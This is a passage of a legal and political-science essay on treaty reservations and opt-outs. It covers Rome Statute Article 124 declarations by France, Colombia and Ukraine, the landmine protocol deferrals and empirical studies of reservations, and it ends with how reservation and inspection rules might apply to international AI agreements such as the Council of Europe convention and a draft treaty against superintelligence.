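Article 120 of the Rome Statute bars all reservations, but Article 124 allows a state to declare, when it becomes a party, that it does not accept the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes allegedly committed "by its nationals or on its territory". The declaration lasts for seven years after the Statute enters into force for that state, and the state can withdraw it at any time.

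Guideline 1.1.6 of the Guide to Practice classes such an authorised exclusion as a reservation, so Article 124 conflicts with the ban on reservations in Article 120. Two diplomats who prepared a review of Article 124 in 2009 recorded this objection in a paper annexed to the Assembly of States Parties' *Chair's Background paper on Article 124* (2015). The better answer is that the drafters made one exception to the ban. Any part of a declaration that goes beyond Article 124 is invalid under Article 120.

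Under Guideline 1.5.3, if a treaty invites a party to accept an additional obligation or choose between provisions, the party's statement doing so is not a reservation, even if it contains conditions. Article 12(3) of the Rome Statute similarly lets non-members accept the Court's jurisdiction without joining. States that do nothing are bound under an opt-out clause but not under an opt-in clause, which matters if governments tend to keep the default, as people in experiments often do.

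### A compromise on the last day

In early July 1998, delegations at the Rome conference still disagreed about the Court's jurisdiction. One plan would have let members accept or reject jurisdiction for particular crimes and periods. A French plan would have required the consent of the states concerned. Human Rights Watch (1998) reported that France repeated its call on 9 July for members to be able to block war crimes prosecutions of their nationals, case by case or altogether. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine ratifies Rome Statute but must address concerns over ICC jurisdiction*, France feared "politically motivated or frivolous prosecutions" of its personnel on UN peacekeeping missions.

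Article 124 first appeared in the draft on the morning of 17 July, the last day of the conference. Delegations could record their views on it only after the conference had adopted the Statute. The human rights federation FIDH, in *The road doesn't stop at Rome*, attributed the clause largely to the French delegation and criticised the French foreign minister for calling it "a good compromise". The legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum writes in Just Security's *Unforced Error* that a few powerful states led by France had threatened not to sign without this kind of protection.

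The Rome Statute was drafted in a hurry. In November 1998 the United States complained that the text opened for signature differed from the one adopted hours earlier, including in Article 124. The Secretary-General then proposed to restore that article. The United Nations' *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* records the complaint.

France got much less than it had asked for. It could exclude war crimes once, for a fixed period, but could not veto individual cases. Members also had to review Article 124 at their first review conference, which suggests that many delegations expected to remove it.

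### France and Colombia

France ratified the Rome Statute in June 2000. Its seven-year opt-out began when the Statute entered into force on 1 July 2002 and would have ended on 30 June 2009, but France withdrew its declaration on 13 August 2008. Colombia, which was fighting guerrilla groups, ratified in August 2002 and kept its declaration until it expired on 31 October 2009. The United Nations record contains no objection to either declaration.

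Members reacted differently when Uruguay declared that it would apply the Statute in strict accordance with its constitution. Eight European governments objected that this was a reservation, which Article 120 prohibits, and six of them added that Uruguay would not benefit from it. Uruguay denied in July 2003 that it had made a reservation, but withdrew the declaration in February 2008, less than six years after making it. Members therefore did enforce the ban on reservations against a statement that Article 124 did not cover.

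France's declaration that the war crimes provisions cover only conventional weapons, by contrast, had no end date. New Zealand declared that such a limit would be inconsistent with humanitarian law. The French declaration was still on the record in June 2024, almost sixteen years after France gave up its opt-out. France probably cares more about its nuclear weapons than about temporary protection from prosecution, so the end date may not explain the whole difference. But because Colombia's opt-out had an end date, nobody had to persuade Colombia to give it up.

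### What Ukraine declared

Ukraine signed the Statute in January 2000 and ratified it on 25 October 2024. ZMINA (2025), a Ukrainian human rights group, attributes the delay partly to a supposed need to amend the constitution and to myths about the Court. Before ratifying, Ukraine had accepted the Court's jurisdiction as a non-member under Article 12(3). Its second acceptance, in 2015, covers crimes committed on Ukrainian territory since 20 February 2014 and has no end date. The Court relied on this acceptance when it issued an arrest warrant for President Putin.

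Ukrainian military and security officials were reportedly worried about being prosecuted, according to Lawfare. The International Bar Association's *Ukraine overcomes challenges to become 125th country to ratify Rome Statute* reports that Iryna Mudra, a Ukrainian official, said ratification would have been impossible without the declaration.

Ukraine has declared that for seven years it will not accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over war crimes "when it is likely that the crime was committed by its nationals" (United Nations depositary notice, *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, 2024). The period began on 1 January 2025 and will run until the end of 2031 unless Ukraine withdraws the declaration.

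Ukraine's wording applies when one of its nationals probably committed the crime, whereas Article 124 requires only an allegation. If prosecutors cannot tell which army shelled a village, someone has to estimate the probability that Ukrainian forces did it before knowing whether the Court has jurisdiction, and the declaration does not specify who. More importantly, Ukraine left out the words "or on its territory", which France and Colombia had both included. It wanted to exclude its own soldiers from the Court's jurisdiction while keeping Russian soldiers in Ukraine subject to it.

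The table shows who could be tried for a war crime committed after 1 January 2025, depending on how judges read the declaration.

| Reading | Ukrainian soldier in Ukraine | Russian soldier in Ukraine | Ukrainian soldier in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's aim: only its own nationals are exempt, wherever they act | No | Yes | No |
| Article 124 requires a state to exclude both nationals and territory | No | No | No |
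| The declaration removes only jurisdiction based on nationality | Yes | Yes | No |
| The 2015 acceptance continues alongside membership | Yes | Yes | No |
| The declaration is invalid and Ukraine is a full member | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column describes a real situation, because Ukrainian forces had entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Russia is not a member, so the Court could try a Ukrainian for a crime committed entirely there only on the basis of Ukraine's own membership.

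### Whether it is a disguised reservation

Ukraine's best argument rests on the word "or" in Article 124. In one passage of a standard commentary on the Statute, Andreas Zimmermann wrote that a state may exclude crimes by its nationals, crimes on its territory, or both. Ukraine might add that a state entitled to exclude both limits the Court's jurisdiction less by excluding only one.

Kevin Jon Heller, an academic who also advised the Court's prosecutor, rejected this in Opinio Juris' *Legal Issues Regarding Ukraine's Potential Art. 124 Declaration* (2024). He acknowledged that the text was not conclusive and relied on the Court's practice of dealing with whole situations instead of one side in a conflict. When Uganda tried to refer only the rebels of the Lord's Resistance Army, the prosecutor made clear that he would investigate crimes by any group. The judges have also held that a non-member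 that accepts jurisdiction under Article 12(3) cannot limit it to its enemies. Heller pointed out that another passage of Zimmermann's commentary seems to contradict the first, because it treats an Article 124 declaration as a complete bar covering both nationals and territory.

Dannenbaum agreed that a declaration more plausibly covers both nationality and territory, and warned that this could give Russian soldiers a seven-year exemption they did not have before. He argued that even if Ukraine could refuse only jurisdiction based on nationality, it would still have accepted jurisdiction based on territory, so the Court could try a Ukrainian for a crime in Ukraine on the same basis as a Russian.

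Whether the Court can still try crimes committed in Ukraine may depend on whether Ukraine's 2015 acceptance of its jurisdiction remains in force. Some scholars think a state cannot withdraw such an acceptance for a conflict already before the Court. Heller thought the judges might allow a state to end it on a year's notice, since otherwise governments would avoid open-ended acceptances. But he thought Ukraine had to withdraw it formally, and the declarations deposited with its ratification contain no such notice. Most likely, therefore, the Court can still try soldiers of both armies for crimes in Ukraine, and the opt-out protects only Ukrainians who act abroad.

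Ukraine's statement openly cites Article 124 of the Rome Statute, so "disguised" is not quite the right word for it. So far as the statement excludes only jurisdiction based on nationality, Ukraine can reasonably call it an authorised reservation. If Ukraine claims that its soldiers are exempt in places where Russian soldiers are not, Article 124 probably doesn't authorise that exclusion, and Article 120 then forbids it.

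If the declaration were found invalid, the problem of severance would arise again. Mudra's remark suggests that Ukraine would not have joined without the exemption, which could rebut the presumption that it is bound anyway. But Ukraine had already accepted the Court's jurisdiction over its soldiers at home for a decade. Unlike most arms control disputes, this one can be decided by judges, if the prosecutor charges a Ukrainian or a Russian defendant argues that the declaration protects him too.

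### Reactions, and an article that is hard to delete

Human Rights Watch (2024) said that Ukraine's plan to make a declaration under Article 124 cast doubt on its commitment to justice for all victims. *Ukraine's Perspective on the Long-Awaited Ratification of the Rome Statute* (Opinio Juris, 2024) called the plan a "pick-and-choose approach" contrary to the Statute's purpose, and reported that Ukraine had consulted the Court's Registry confidentially. *Ukraine and Article 124 Rome Statute* (*International Criminal Law Review*, 2025) raised concerns about selecting defendants by the group they belong to. Ukrainian legal advisers answered that the declaration removed risks for the military without harming efforts to prosecute Russians. The Court welcomed Ukraine as a member.

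At their 2010 review conference in Kampala, member states could not agree to delete Article 124. One delegation proposed a sunset clause that would make the article expire after a fixed time, but the conference kept the text unchanged and scheduled another review. In November 2015, nine years before Ukraine used the article, the Assembly of States Parties adopted its deletion by consensus. Some states argued unsuccessfully that the deletion could take effect without the usual ratifications because the Statute itself had provided for the review.

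Seven-eighths of the members must ratify the deletion of article 124, which means 110 if there are 125 members. By May 2026, 27 had done so, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to article 124 of the Rome Statute*. France has ratified it, but Colombia and Ukraine have not. Four of the 27 ratified after Ukraine's declaration, though there is no evidence that they were reacting to it. At the average pace since 2015, reaching 110 would take about thirty more years. The drafters put a time limit on each declaration but not on the article itself, and the sunset proposal would have added one.

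### Deferred standards for landmines

The Technical Annex to Amended Protocol II requires anti-personnel mines to produce a metal-detector signal equivalent to at least eight grams of iron. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must also destroy themselves within 30 days, with a failure rate of at most 10 per cent. A back-up mechanism must deactivate the rest, so that no more than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days. Other anti-personnel mines must meet the same standard if soldiers lay them outside marked and guarded areas.

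States with large stocks of older mines could not meet these standards at once. When consenting to the protocol, a state could therefore declare that it would defer the detectability rule for mines made before 1997 and the self-destruction rules for mines made before the protocol took effect. Deferrals could last up to nine years from the protocol's entry into force on 3 December 1998, so all of them ended by 3 December 2007. Five states used the option, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

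| State | Protocol in force for it | Detectability | Self-destruction, scattered mines | Self-destruction, other mines | Time left until December 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | May 1999 | Deferred | Deferred | Deferred | About 8½ years |
| Pakistan | September 1999 | Deferred | Deferred | Deferred | About 8 years |
| Ukraine | June 2000 | Not deferred | Deferred | Deferred | About 7½ years |
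| Belarus | September 2004 | Not deferred | Not deferred | Deferred | About 3 years |
| Russia | September 2005 | Deferred | Deferred | Deferred | About 2 years |

Hungary expressly declined the nine years and promised to apply the standards even before the protocol took effect.

It is only partly clear whether the five states complied in 2007. For Belarus and Ukraine the question no longer mattered much, because both had joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Both later missed that treaty's deadline for destroying stocks, but keeping old mines in storage did not breach the protocol's standards, which concern the mines a state uses.

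China, Pakistan and Russia have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The protocol has no inspectors, and parties describe their own compliance in annual reports, which the United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* collects. Outsiders therefore depend largely on the three governments' word that they had altered or set aside their older mines by the deadline. According to Reaching Critical Will, 46 states expressed deep concern in 2024 about reports that Russia was violating the parent convention. This general complaint does not establish whether Russia met the deferred standards.

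### The terms of an opt-out

A deferral under the mines protocol suspended the less important obligation. The state still had to observe the rules protecting civilians from mines, minimise its use of substandard mines and meet part of the self-destruction and self-deactivation standard. Article 124 of the Rome Statute removes the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes, one of the categories of crime it was created to try, and the Statute requires nothing in return. War crimes remain illegal, and Ukraine must still prosecute them under the Geneva Conventions, but two of the three states that used the opt-out were at war and so excluded the Court where it was most likely to be needed.

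Article 124 gives each state that uses it its own seven years, however late it joins, while the protocol set one final date for everyone. The common date gave early joiners more time and ended the option without an amendment. Had the Rome drafters counted seven years from July 2002, Article 124 would have expired before Ukraine joined. But a common date leaves late joiners little or no time to adjust, though they may have had longer to prepare.

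States could claim either opt-out only on joining, and could not renew it. Limiting the opt-outs to new members stops a government from suspending an obligation once it wants to violate it. Neither these opt-outs nor reservations would have helped the states that left the Mine Ban Treaty, because those states had already joined.

Under both treaties a state sends its declaration to the Secretary-General, who circulates it to the other parties. They can then see which obligation the state has suspended and work out when it resumes, whereas they learned of the American exemptions from chemical inspections only through domestic legislation. Notice of the opt-out is not enough if the other parties cannot easily see whether the state later complies. When a Rome Statute declaration expires, the Court's jurisdiction begins without any action by the state. When a mines deferral expired, the state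 had to change its stocks or plans, and the protocol did not require a special declaration that it had done so.

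## What statistical studies find about reservations, participation and compliance

Defenders of reservations argue that they bring in states that would otherwise stay outside a treaty, while critics argue that they weaken compliance. Political scientists have tested parts of both claims, almost entirely on human rights treaties. They know fairly well which governments make reservations and against which duties. They know much less about the effects of reservations, because a government that means to break a rule has the most reason to reserve against it, and because nobody can observe how many states would have joined on other terms.

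### Which governments make reservations

Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, found that liberal democracies had attached more RUDs to six core human rights treaties than other parties had. This is the expected result if reservations are mainly how conscientious governments handle real conflicts between a treaty and their own law, whereas liberal democracies should make fewer reservations than other states if they are mainly a means of escape.

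That supports the kinder account only up to a point. A simple count gives a reservation about dispute procedures the same weight as one that exempts a country's whole family law. It also misses governments that join without reservations and then ignore the treaty, as Italy did with the Geneva Protocol. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) cites the legal scholar Ryan Goodman for the view that undemocratic governments that do not take international law seriously feel less need to reserve. It also cites Miles and Posner, who found that the average European country makes reservations to 44 per cent of the multilateral treaties it joins, compared with 17 per cent for the average Latin American country. Regime type alone can hardly explain a gap of that size, since Latin America has many democracies too.

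Hill (2016), in *Avoiding Obligation*, offers a less flattering reason why democracies might reserve more. Hill measured how far each country's own law protects civil, political and personal integrity rights, and compared this with what the treaties require. Governments were more likely to make reservations when their domestic standards were laxer than the treaty's and their courts were likely to enforce the treaty. A government with compliant judges risks little by accepting a treaty in full, but democracies usually have independent judges who may hold them to it. Hill's measure covers only protection in law, which may differ a good deal from how the police behave.

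McKibben and Western (2018), in *'Reserved Ratification'*, also start from domestic politics. They recorded and classified the reservations that states made to human rights treaties registered with the United Nations. They then used event history analysis, which follows each state over time and estimates what makes an event more likely. They argue that leaders foresee how legislators and judges could use a treaty against them and choose the type of reservation that would prevent that particular challenge. Countries with common law or Islamic law systems were also more likely to reserve. However, McKibben and Western infer what leaders foresaw from what those leaders did. Cautious foreign ministry lawyers who routinely check every treaty against national law might produce much the same pattern.

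Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020), in *Reserving Rights*, studied individual paragraphs of the ten core human rights treaties instead of whole ratifications. They classed an obligation as demanding if it was strong, precise and required action at home. One example is the torture convention's ban on sending anyone to a country where there are substantial grounds to expect torture. About 40 per cent of the provisions qualified. States were more likely to reserve against these provisions, and state characteristics such as regime type and legal system did not fully explain the pattern. The classification depends on the coders' judgement, and a demanding obligation may also be badly drafted.

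If governments treat weapons treaties the same way, they will reserve against the duties they find most burdensome, which are often the duties their rivals care about most. The American reservation on incendiary weapons fits this pattern. The early reservations to the Genocide Convention fit it less well, since eight governments rejected the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice and none reserved against the prohibition of genocide.

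### Whether states with reservations behave worse

In a 2024 study, political scientists tested the critics' claim on the 1979 convention on discrimination against women. They followed countries from 1981 to 2019 and used several statistical models, including one suited to outcomes on a ranked scale and one that tries to correct for which states join. Women's rights were less likely to improve in states that ratified with reservations than in states that ratified without them. States with worse records on women's rights made reservations to the articles the researchers considered central, while states with better records made them to procedural or less important articles. On average, 29 states had made a reservation to each central article, compared with seven for each other article that had drawn any.

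The result is plausible, but there are problems with the measurements. The researchers used two indices of women's social rights, and the correlation between them was only 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The five articles they treated as central also include Article 29, on settling disputes between states. A government that excludes Article 29 is not claiming a right to discriminate, just as Rwanda was not claiming a right to commit genocide when it excluded the International Court's jurisdiction. Grouping reservations about dispute settlement with reservations about women's rights makes the difference between central and other articles harder to interpret.

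In the same data, more democratic countries joined at higher rates and were less likely to make reservations, the opposite of what Neumayer found across six treaties. Wealthier countries made more reservations. The women's convention may be unusual because many of the reservations to it concern religious family law. Given the conflicting findings, it is unsafe to generalize that democracies make more or fewer reservations.

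### Who would have joined anyway

The larger problem is selection. Suppose that 50 states join the treaty capping each party at 100 launchers, and ten of them reserve the right to keep extra launchers for coastal defence. Ten years later those ten have 118 launchers on average, and the other forty have 97. The 21-launcher difference does not measure the effect of the reservations, because the ten states wanted more launchers in the first place. That effect depends on what they would have done if reservations had been impossible.

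If the ten states would have stayed out of the treaty without reservations and kept 125 launchers each, the reservations reduced their arsenals by seven launchers each. If they would have joined anyway and kept to 100, the reservations increased their arsenals by 18 each. The data would be the same in both cases. Better launcher counts would not show which case is true, because no government had to decide whether to join without reservations.

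A Heckman selection model, one of the methods used in research on the women's convention, addresses part of this problem. It estimates which states are likely to join, then uses that estimate to correct the comparison among members. To do this reliably, researchers need a variable that affects whether a state joins but doesn't otherwise affect how it behaves afterwards, and such variables are hard to find. This correction also does not make states with reservations comparable to states without them.

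Negotiators create a second selection problem when they decide whether to ban reservations. The governments behind the Mine Ban Treaty barred them after deciding to go ahead without the biggest users of mines, so the treaty started with members who mostly agreed with it. If other negotiators also ban reservations where they expect wide support, treaties with bans will look popular even if the ban put some states off. But negotiators might also ban reservations where they most fear that states will try to evade obligations, in which case such treaties would look worse than they are. Without knowing which motive is more common, researchers can't tell whether comparing treaties with and without bans makes the bans look better or worse than they are.

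Evidence about participation therefore consists mostly of plausible cases. Koremenos and Hong describe how Islamic states joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, whose Article 21 deals with adoption. Most of these states do not permit adoption, but many have *kafala*, a kind of permanent foster care in which the child does not take the family's name or inherit from it. Kuwait, Oman and the United Arab Emirates reserved against the article and accepted most of the rest. By December 2012, fifteen states had reserved against it, including Canada, which wanted to respect customary care among its indigenous peoples. Some of the fifteen would plausibly have refused to join without a reservation. But negotiators might also have found wording that satisfied them, and Kuwait's government might have joined anyway and ignored the article.

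A rule change that states did not choose for themselves would provide more convincing evidence. If the deletion of Article 124 of the Rome Statute ever takes effect, researchers could compare how quickly hesitant states join before and after the opt-out disappears. Even then, the states that had not yet joined would be unusually reluctant, which would complicate the comparison.

### Whether objections lead to withdrawal

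A reservation does less damage if other parties can persuade the state that made it to withdraw it. Political scientists have examined whether this happens, using nine human rights treaties between 1966 and 2014. They found 597 incidents of objection, most often by the Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Finland and Norway. About 30 per cent of objections alleged a conflict with the treaty's object and purpose. The researchers first modelled which states made reservations to each treaty paragraph, and then which of those states withdrew them.

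In the fullest model, each objection after the first raised the likelihood of withdrawal by roughly one percentage point, and the effect levelled off after a handful of objections. A country was about 12 percentage points more likely to withdraw a reservation in a year when the treaty's expert committee was reviewing its record. Pakistan, for example, had entered a reservation refusing to recognise the authority of the committee that monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It withdrew the reservation in 2011, after objections from several governments and pressure from campaigners.

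The figure for reviews may be partly an artefact. As the researchers describe their coding, a country scores one if it is under review in the year it withdraws a reservation, and zero otherwise. If that is literally true, a country that went through five reviews and kept its reservation throughout would score zero, so reviews and withdrawals would be correlated by construction. The finding on objections does not have this flaw, but the data include only public objections, and governments that object in public often press the same point in private.

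The model also relies on the assumption that a country's legal system affects whether it makes a reservation but has no separate effect on whether it withdraws one. This is doubtful because a government that excluded an article for conflicting with Islamic law still has the same law to change when it considers withdrawing the reservation.

The arms control record is consistent with objections having a small effect on whether states withdraw reservations. Uruguay withdrew its declaration on the Rome Statute, which is not an arms control treaty, after eight objections, while the United States has kept its reservation on incendiary weapons despite seventeen. If the estimate is right, regular review by independent experts has a larger effect, but few arms control treaties have anything like the human rights committees. The eighteen governments that fully withdrew their reservations to the Geneva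 Protocol did so without such a committee, though most no longer had any use for a right to retaliate.

### Why human rights results may not carry over to weapons

Newer data have the same limit. *Introducing the CEDAW ROCS dataset* (Kreutzer 2024) compiles reservations and objections to the women's convention, a treaty researchers already knew comparatively well. A state that denies its own citizens religious freedom does not take that freedom from people elsewhere. Parisi and Ševčenko therefore exempt human rights treaties from their account of reciprocity, since a Taliban reservation allowing the denial of education to girls would hardly benefit the United States. Arms control differs because a state that keeps nerve gas endangers its neighbours, which may then want nerve gas too.

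This changes what researchers should measure. The research on the women's convention examined the conduct of states that had made reservations. Under a weapons treaty, much of the harm might appear in the conduct of other states, as rivals delay destroying their stocks, demand their own exemptions or leave. A statistical comparison of states with and without reservations could miss this. If A's 20 extra launchers led B and C to keep 20 more as well, all three states would look equally bad, and the reservation would appear to have had no effect.

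Koremenos and Hong provide the best available comparison across subjects, using a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. Trained coders recorded each agreement's terms, and another pair judged what obstacles to cooperation the negotiators had faced. The table gives percentages of the agreements in each subject area.

| | Economics | Environment | Human rights | Security |
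|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agreements | 103 | 43 | 41 | 47 |
| Drew at least one reservation | 1 | 2 | 32 | 13 |
| Text very precise | 36 | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| States strongly preferred different terms | 18 | 19 | 56 | 26 |
| States had to settle on one exact outcome | 30 | 14 | 5 | 45 |
| States had an incentive to cheat | 37 | 40 | 27 | 26 |

The 13 per cent figure for security represents only six of 47 agreements. It understates how often states make reservations to security treaties that are open to many states, because the sample includes bilateral agreements, in which a reservation in the ordinary sense is impossible. The figure also reflects only the reservations states made, not the clauses that allowed or forbade them, so an agreement could have no reservations because no state wanted one or because the text prohibited them.

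They explain the difference by distinguishing disputes over which terms to adopt from situations in which an agreement is worth having only if all parties do exactly the same thing. Suppose a treaty abolishes child labour, and some governments define a child as anyone under 18 while others say under 15. The stricter governments would like the others to match them, but they still prefer this treaty to none, so reservations are tolerable. Now suppose that New START had required the two sides only to "reduce ballistic weapons". If one side cut far more than the other, it might be worse off than with no treaty at all, so reservations to this kind of agreement are dangerous.

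Security agreements were nine times as likely as human rights agreements to need one exact outcome, but coders judged incentives to cheat to be about equally common in both. This similarity is surprising, and part of the explanation may be that the human rights group includes bilateral agreements on how each country treats the other's workers, where each side is tempted to save money on foreigners.

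Koremenos and Hong tested their explanation on how precise the agreements were. In a simple comparison, human rights agreements were clearly vaguer than security agreements. Once they accounted for the number of parties and the obstacles to cooperation, the difference shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. They report that reservations follow the same logic. The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that the coders had to infer the obstacles partly from the agreements themselves, and a treaty with exact numbers can easily give the impression that exact numbers were necessary.

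### Reservations, vague wording and depth

Vague wording can serve much the same purpose as a reservation. The American Convention on Human Rights protects life by law "in general, from the moment of conception". Koremenos and Hong trace the words "in general" to a disagreement among the 23 members of the Organization of American States, 12 of which permitted abortion in some cases. No state had to make a reservation on the point because the text left it open. The negotiators of the test-ban treaty similarly left the meaning of "nuclear explosion" open, and prohibited reservations to the article that contains the term.

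So a ban on reservations might keep a treaty's membership high but weaken its text. Koremenos and Hong cite the legal scholars Laurence Helfer and Edward Swaine for the argument that states would draft much weaker treaties if reservations were harder to make. On this view, studies that compare only membership miss the effect on what the treaty requires. A treaty that caps launchers at 150 and bans reservations might attract more states than one with a cap of 100 and a few exemptions, yet leave more launchers in the world. The argument is reasonable but hard to test, because researchers would have to know what the negotiators would have written under another rule.

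A treaty's default may matter as much as what it permits. Jean Galbraith, an American legal scholar, argued in 2013 that states tend to keep the default, whether the clause invites them to opt in or to opt out. The International Court of Justice offers a rough illustration. About nine in ten parties to the Genocide Convention have left in place the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty, but only about 75 of the 193 members of the United Nations have made the separate declaration that accepts its jurisdiction in general. Some of the difference must arise because the general declaration exposes a government to many more lawsuits.

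### Membership with and without a ban

Ten weapons treaties open to every state can be sorted by their rule on reservations. Figures marked "about" are rounded.

| Treaty | Rule on reservations | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Silent | About 190 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Silent | About 190 |
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Silent | 147 |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980) | Silent | About 130 |
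| Arms Trade Treaty (2013) | Compatible reservations allowed | 118 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Banned for the articles | 193 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996), not in force | Banned for the articles | About 180 |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Banned | 162 |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Banned | About 110 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Banned | About 75 |

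A comparison of ten treaties gives little evidence on whether allowing reservations brings states in, because the result depends on the choice of average and on a single treaty. The five treaties without a ban on reservations have a mean of 155 parties and the five with one have a mean of 144, but the medians are 147 without a ban and 162 with one. Leaving out the nuclear prohibition treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, raises the mean for treaties with a ban to 161.

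The treaties differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their membership to isolate the effect of reservation rules. States have had a century to join the Geneva Protocol and less than ten years to join the nuclear prohibition treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-members and the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with civil nuclear energy, so governments had reasons to join them unrelated to reservations. States that join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can choose among its protocols, so the lack of a ban on reservations is only one source of its flexibility.

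Counting parties also gives a small state such as Tonga the same weight as a military power such as Russia. The United States, Russia and India are not parties to the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits reservations, or to the Arms Trade Treaty, which permits them. All three joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which required much less of them.

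## Reservation clauses for an AI agreement

The Council of Europe (2024) convention on artificial intelligence, opened for signature that September, allows a single reservation, which concerns federal constitutions. The drafters could be this strict because they had already left national defence out of the text. A 2025 draft agreement against superintelligence covers military data centres. It has no article on reservations, but it gives the United States and China a veto over some inspections, which would serve either of them better than a reservation. A ban on reservations will therefore do little to protect the core of an AI agreement unless the agreement also settles how parties verify military computing.

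### A convention that leaves out defence

The Council of Europe's AI convention obliges parties to keep the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Articles 33 and 34, a federal state may reserve the right to accept only the obligations that fit its constitutional division of powers, as long as the convention still applies to its central government. On matters under the control of its states or provinces, the federal government then only has to recommend the convention to them and encourage them to act. Article 34 rules out any other reservation.

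Article 3 contains much larger exclusions, which every party can use without making a reservation. National defence is outside the convention's scope, so a government needs no reservation to keep a secret military data centre out of it. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and its own democratic institutions. Article 3 also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

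On joining, each party must also declare whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or deal with those companies by "other appropriate measures", and it may change its answer at any time. The Dutch government's treaty register, Verdragenbank, lists these declarations in *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*. Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union declared that it would apply the principles through its own AI Act. Under the Guide to Practice these declarations are not reservations, because the treaty itself offers the choice. Parties must also consider banning uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) leaves each party to decide which uses those are.

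Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Albania as the twenty-first signatory, in June 2026. By then only the European Union had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, to enter into force. It is weak evidence that strict reservations clauses suit AI, because its exclusions are so large and it has only one ratification.

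The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. If they produce a new protocol without its own clause on reservations, general treaty law will apply to it, as it did to the American reservation on incendiary weapons.

### The draft agreement against superintelligence

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, published a far more demanding text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states stop work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can develop it safely. The draft bans any training run (the computation that produces a model) of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or FLOP, and requires approval for runs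 above 10²² FLOP. Each party must also move any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities and accept continuous monitoring there.

None of the fifteen articles mentions reservations. Several follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the draft does not copy that convention's ban on them.

Article VII varies the method of verification at secret sites. A technical body would set the checks for each facility according to how likely it is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues explain that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI. They concede that different treatment could damage the agreement if it seems unfair.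 The training cap still applies at these sites, and if the technical body cannot get enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off.

That safeguard is weaker for the United States and China, which at first are the only members of the draft's Executive Council. Each can veto any decision of the technical body, including a decision to switch off its own military chips. A challenge inspection of a suspected secret site needs the Council's consensus, so each could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. An American President who refused a chemical weapons inspection under section 307 would breach the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a veto under the superintelligence draft would be lawful.

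The Council also controls amendments to the agreement, which take effect once its members reach consensus. Other parties can only make recommendations. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can immediately change the training thresholds for thirty days. By contrast, every party must accept an amendment to the Council of Europe's convention.

A party to the superintelligence draft may withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must surrender or disable its larger groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After it leaves, other parties may still act against it, with force as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

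*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adapts many of the same provisions to an agreement among many states. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. The council approves challenge inspections by majority vote, so no government can veto an inspection on its own territory.

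### One state's military data centres

Suppose an agreement has three core obligations, with thresholds from the MIRI draft. No party may carry out or permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each party must declare every site with more computing power than 16 H100s, and must admit inspectors to any declared or suspected site. State A is willing to join, but it has military data centres with 10,000 H100s each, and its generals do not want foreign inspectors inside them.

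Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working at half their peak speed, need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. At the same efficiency, one of A's centres would reach the cap in a little over a day. In 100 days it could complete a run about 85 times the size of the cap.

The table shows what A could lawfully exclude under six possible rules, either by a reservation or by an exemption written into the text. The last two rows assume that negotiators offer flexibility only on inspection.

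| Rule in the agreement | Exclude the centres from inspection | Exclude them from declaration | Exclude them from the training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Open to argument | Probably not | No |
| Object-and-purpose test | Open to argument | Probably not | No |
| Two-tier ban | No, but A may contest procedures in an annex | No, unless an annex defines "site" | No, unless an annex sets the figure |
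| Total ban | No | No | No |
| Ban with a time-limited opt-out | Until a fixed date | No | No |
| Closed list of exceptions | Only listed sites, with substitute checks | No | No |

If the agreement does not mention reservations, A's case for refusing inspection depends on what other parties can learn from outside. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of about 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. But finding a building does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an old one, though power use, heat and network traffic give some clues. They think reasonable assurance about how the chips are used would probably also require cameras, devices on the chips or inspectors. That makes inspection look essential to the agreement, though A could still dispute the technical facts.

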